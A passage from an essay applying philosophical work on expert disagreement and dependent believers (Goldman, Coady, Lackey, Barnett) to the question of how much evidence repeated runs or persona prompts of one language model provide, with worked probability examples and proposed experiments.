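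[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The left-hand bracket is the weight of *X*'s belief alone. If *Y* is a blind follower, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, so *Y* adds nothing. If *Y* follows *X* only 80% of the time, whether *H* is true or false, the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. *Y* adds weight only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong.

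Goldman describes two ways that expert *Y*'s agreement with expert *X* can add evidence. *Y* may have reached the belief without relying on *X*, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who ran a separate experiment. Or *Y* may have listened to *X*'s reasons, looked for objections that *X* had missed, and agreed only after answering them. Goldman also warns that experts who never influence each other may both reflect some third party. Two runs of one model fit this warning closely, with the model's leaning as the third party.

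In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady rejects the general principle that dependent believers add no weight and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, but they are the novice's estimates, and the novice may be unsure how reliable the expert is. People who follow a weather forecaster may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If so, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable and should raise the novice's confidence in the forecast.

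Jennifer Lackey (2013) also argues that the number of people who agree can matter even when their beliefs are not independent, depending on how they came to hold them. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019), her view is that people depend on a source *autonomously* when they assess its reliability, watch for evidence against what they have accepted, and compare it with their other beliefs. Their agreement adds weight even if their belief rests entirely on the source. A person who merely parrots the source adds none, but Lackey attributes this to that person's irrationality, so she needs no special principle about dependence.

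Barnett replies with an invented case about telling the sex of a chicken. Dawn judges by the bird's head movements, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. The millions are all rational and none of them copied anyone, but their number should make no difference, because anyone who knows that they share a method can predict that they will all agree. Barnett concludes that what matters is whether one could have expected the agreement in advance.

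This account handles the earlier objections well. Learning that a follower approves of the expert tells us something if we didn't know whether he would, but once we know that he approves, his agreement on a particular question adds nothing. The value of checking can also be measured. Suppose a student's answers are right 70% of the time, and a friend copies them, catching half of the mistakes and never altering a correct answer. They agree on a correct answer 70% of the time and on a wrong one 15% of the time. When they agree, the odds that the answer is right are therefore 14 to 3, twice the odds for the student alone.

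Parallel runs resemble the chicken-sexers, who are isolated from one another but use the same method, except that sampling adds noise to the runs. Barnett describes a similar case. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, when he gives the opposite answer. Someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. But Barnett also notes that an original document can be useful to someone who has only a photocopy. Users can't look up a model's leaning on free will. They see only its runs, which are like imperfect photocopies of that leaning. Several runs help users reconstruct the leaning, but together they are worth only as much as evidence as the leaning itself.

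### What a persona would have to do

An answer from a run with a persona prompt could in principle be stronger evidence than an answer from another copy of the plain model. On Goldman's account, the persona would have to agree with the plain model more often when the plain model is right than when it is wrong. If the odds that the plain model is right are 7 to 3, and a persona agrees with it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong (again invented figures), agreement raises the odds to 3.5 to 1. If the persona agrees 90% of the time in both cases, its agreement doesn't change the odds.

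A persona that often disagrees with the plain model doesn't automatically meet this condition, because its disagreements may be unrelated to the truth. Simulated philosophers of religion defend theism so reliably that their support for it is predictable from the prompt. The same is true of an instance whose prompt assigns it a position. Its essay may contain a good argument, but the fact that it took that side is not evidence for the position.

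Of Goldman's two routes, the one that bypasses the other believer is only partly open to a persona. No other instance influences its answer, but the answer still comes from the same weights. Different personas may raise different facts, as a cardiologist persona does when it mentions considerations that the default answer omits. If those facts could have led to a different conclusion, agreement with the plain model provides some extra evidence. Goldman's other route requires a persona to examine someone else's reasons, which it can't do in a parallel run. Even in a discussion, instances often change their answers because of something other than each other's reasons.

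Coady's condition isn't met at all, because a user wrote the persona's description and the model filled it in, so the persona never chose the model as a trustworthy source. Lackey's condition is harder to assess. A reasoning model can draft an argument, compare it with other things it learned in training and abandon it, which resembles the checking that Lackey has in mind. But the check uses the same weights as the draft. A persona may well miss the same objections that the model tends to miss, and would then catch hardly any of the mistakes, compared with half for the friend.

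Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers by comparing how often personas repeat the plain model's errors with how often they repeat its correct answers. Kohli did not test persona prompts but says they might change the correlations.

### Judging the argument itself

A strong reply to all of this is that someone who can judge an argument doesn't need to know how many instances gave it. Asked whether people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, one run in a hundred might answer with a counterexample made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man decides to commit a crime, unaware that a device in his brain would force him to go through with it if he hesitated. He doesn't hesitate, so the device never acts. He couldn't have avoided the crime, yet he seems responsible for it. The strength of this example is the same whether one run gives it or all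 hundred do.

Goldman separates two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. The listener may see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, or may only be able to observe how well the speaker argues and infer that the speaker probably knows the subject. The problem of dependent believers arises for listeners who can't assess the reasons directly. A reader who can assess them can search a batch of runs for good arguments, and the search can succeed even if 99% of the output is repetition. Finding one good argument that few runs produce would justify running the whole batch. An argument that appears in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 100 and a 95% chance in a batch of 300.

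The reply depends on the reader's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, and a long search requires the reader to do this very accurately. Suppose a batch contains 200 distinct arguments, two of them good, and a careful reader accepts 90% of good arguments and 5% of bad ones. On average, the reader will accept 1.8 good arguments and 9.9 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted arguments will be good. Further checking can bring the errors close to zero for proofs and simple factual claims, but able people continue to disagree about whether philosophical arguments work, so some bad ones will survive the checking.

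Readers who lack the expertise to judge an argument may instead judge how well the essay is written. Goldman considers quickness and smoothness doubtful signs of knowledge in human debaters, and they are worse signs in language models, which write fluently whether or not the argument is sound. Using other models as judges brings back the original problem, since Kohli found that panels of model judges are worth about two votes.

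The reply is therefore a reason to use many runs to find arguments, but not a reason to trust an argument more because many runs produced it.

### Convergence on the better reasons

Another reply is that if one argument is better than its rivals, competent reasoners will tend to find it, and their agreement will reflect its quality. Barnett points out that two thinkers who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, just because they are reliable. Mathematicians agree on the number of divisors of 196 without copying one another. So frequent agreement among instances doesn't prove that they share a bias.

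This is a serious possibility, but the known causes of convergence, overlapping training text and raters who prefer familiar writing, would make an argument common whether or not it was good. One of Kohli's checks also gives evidence against it. When the nine models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, which reduced their effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. This was a short classification task, though, and reasoning may have a better effect on longer arguments.

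Researchers can't look up whether the favored argument about free will is correct, but they can test whether models favor arguments for their quality. Goldman's remarks on track records suggest a way to begin. Most people can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but they can easily check it on the day. Researchers could likewise collect questions that once divided scientists and that evidence has since settled, put them to models whose training text ends before the settlement, and see how often the favored side proved right. The models would have to be right more often than the majority of experts at the time, since they might otherwise only be repeating the majority view. Forty questions would give a rough answer at best, because a success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Questions that evidence can settle may also differ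 from those that have stayed open for centuries.

For philosophical questions, researchers need a test that changes the reasons but keeps the familiar wording. Suppose most runs defend punishment as a deterrent to crime. The researchers could ask the same question about a society where punishment has no effect on crime. If the runs still appeal to deterrence, the model is producing the argument because it usually accompanies the question. The reverse test would keep the reasons and replace the familiar setting with an invented one. An argument that models produce because of its quality should disappear in the first test and survive in the second. These tests are close to Goldman's own condition, since they check whether the model would have avoided the argument if it had been a bad one. But a model could pass both and still support the wrong side, because detecting that an argument no longer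 applies is easier than determining whether its premises are true.

People could also compare common and rare arguments without knowing which is which. An editor would first rewrite all the arguments in the same plain style so that fluency couldn't influence the result. The most useful judges of an argument would be philosophers who reject its conclusion, because they have no reason to be generous. To limit the influence of familiarity, researchers could choose pairs of arguments that appear about equally often in published philosophy but that models give at very different rates. If the philosophers consistently preferred the arguments that models give more often, the models' agreement would look more like good judgment.

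In a more demanding experiment, researchers would remove every statement of an argument from a small model's training text, then ask the model the question many times. If the argument appeared in a large share of runs, the model would have reached it independently of everyone who had made it before, much like a second eyewitness. Finding every paraphrase to delete would be hard, though, and a small model may be too weak to rediscover a philosophical argument, so a negative result would be difficult to interpret.
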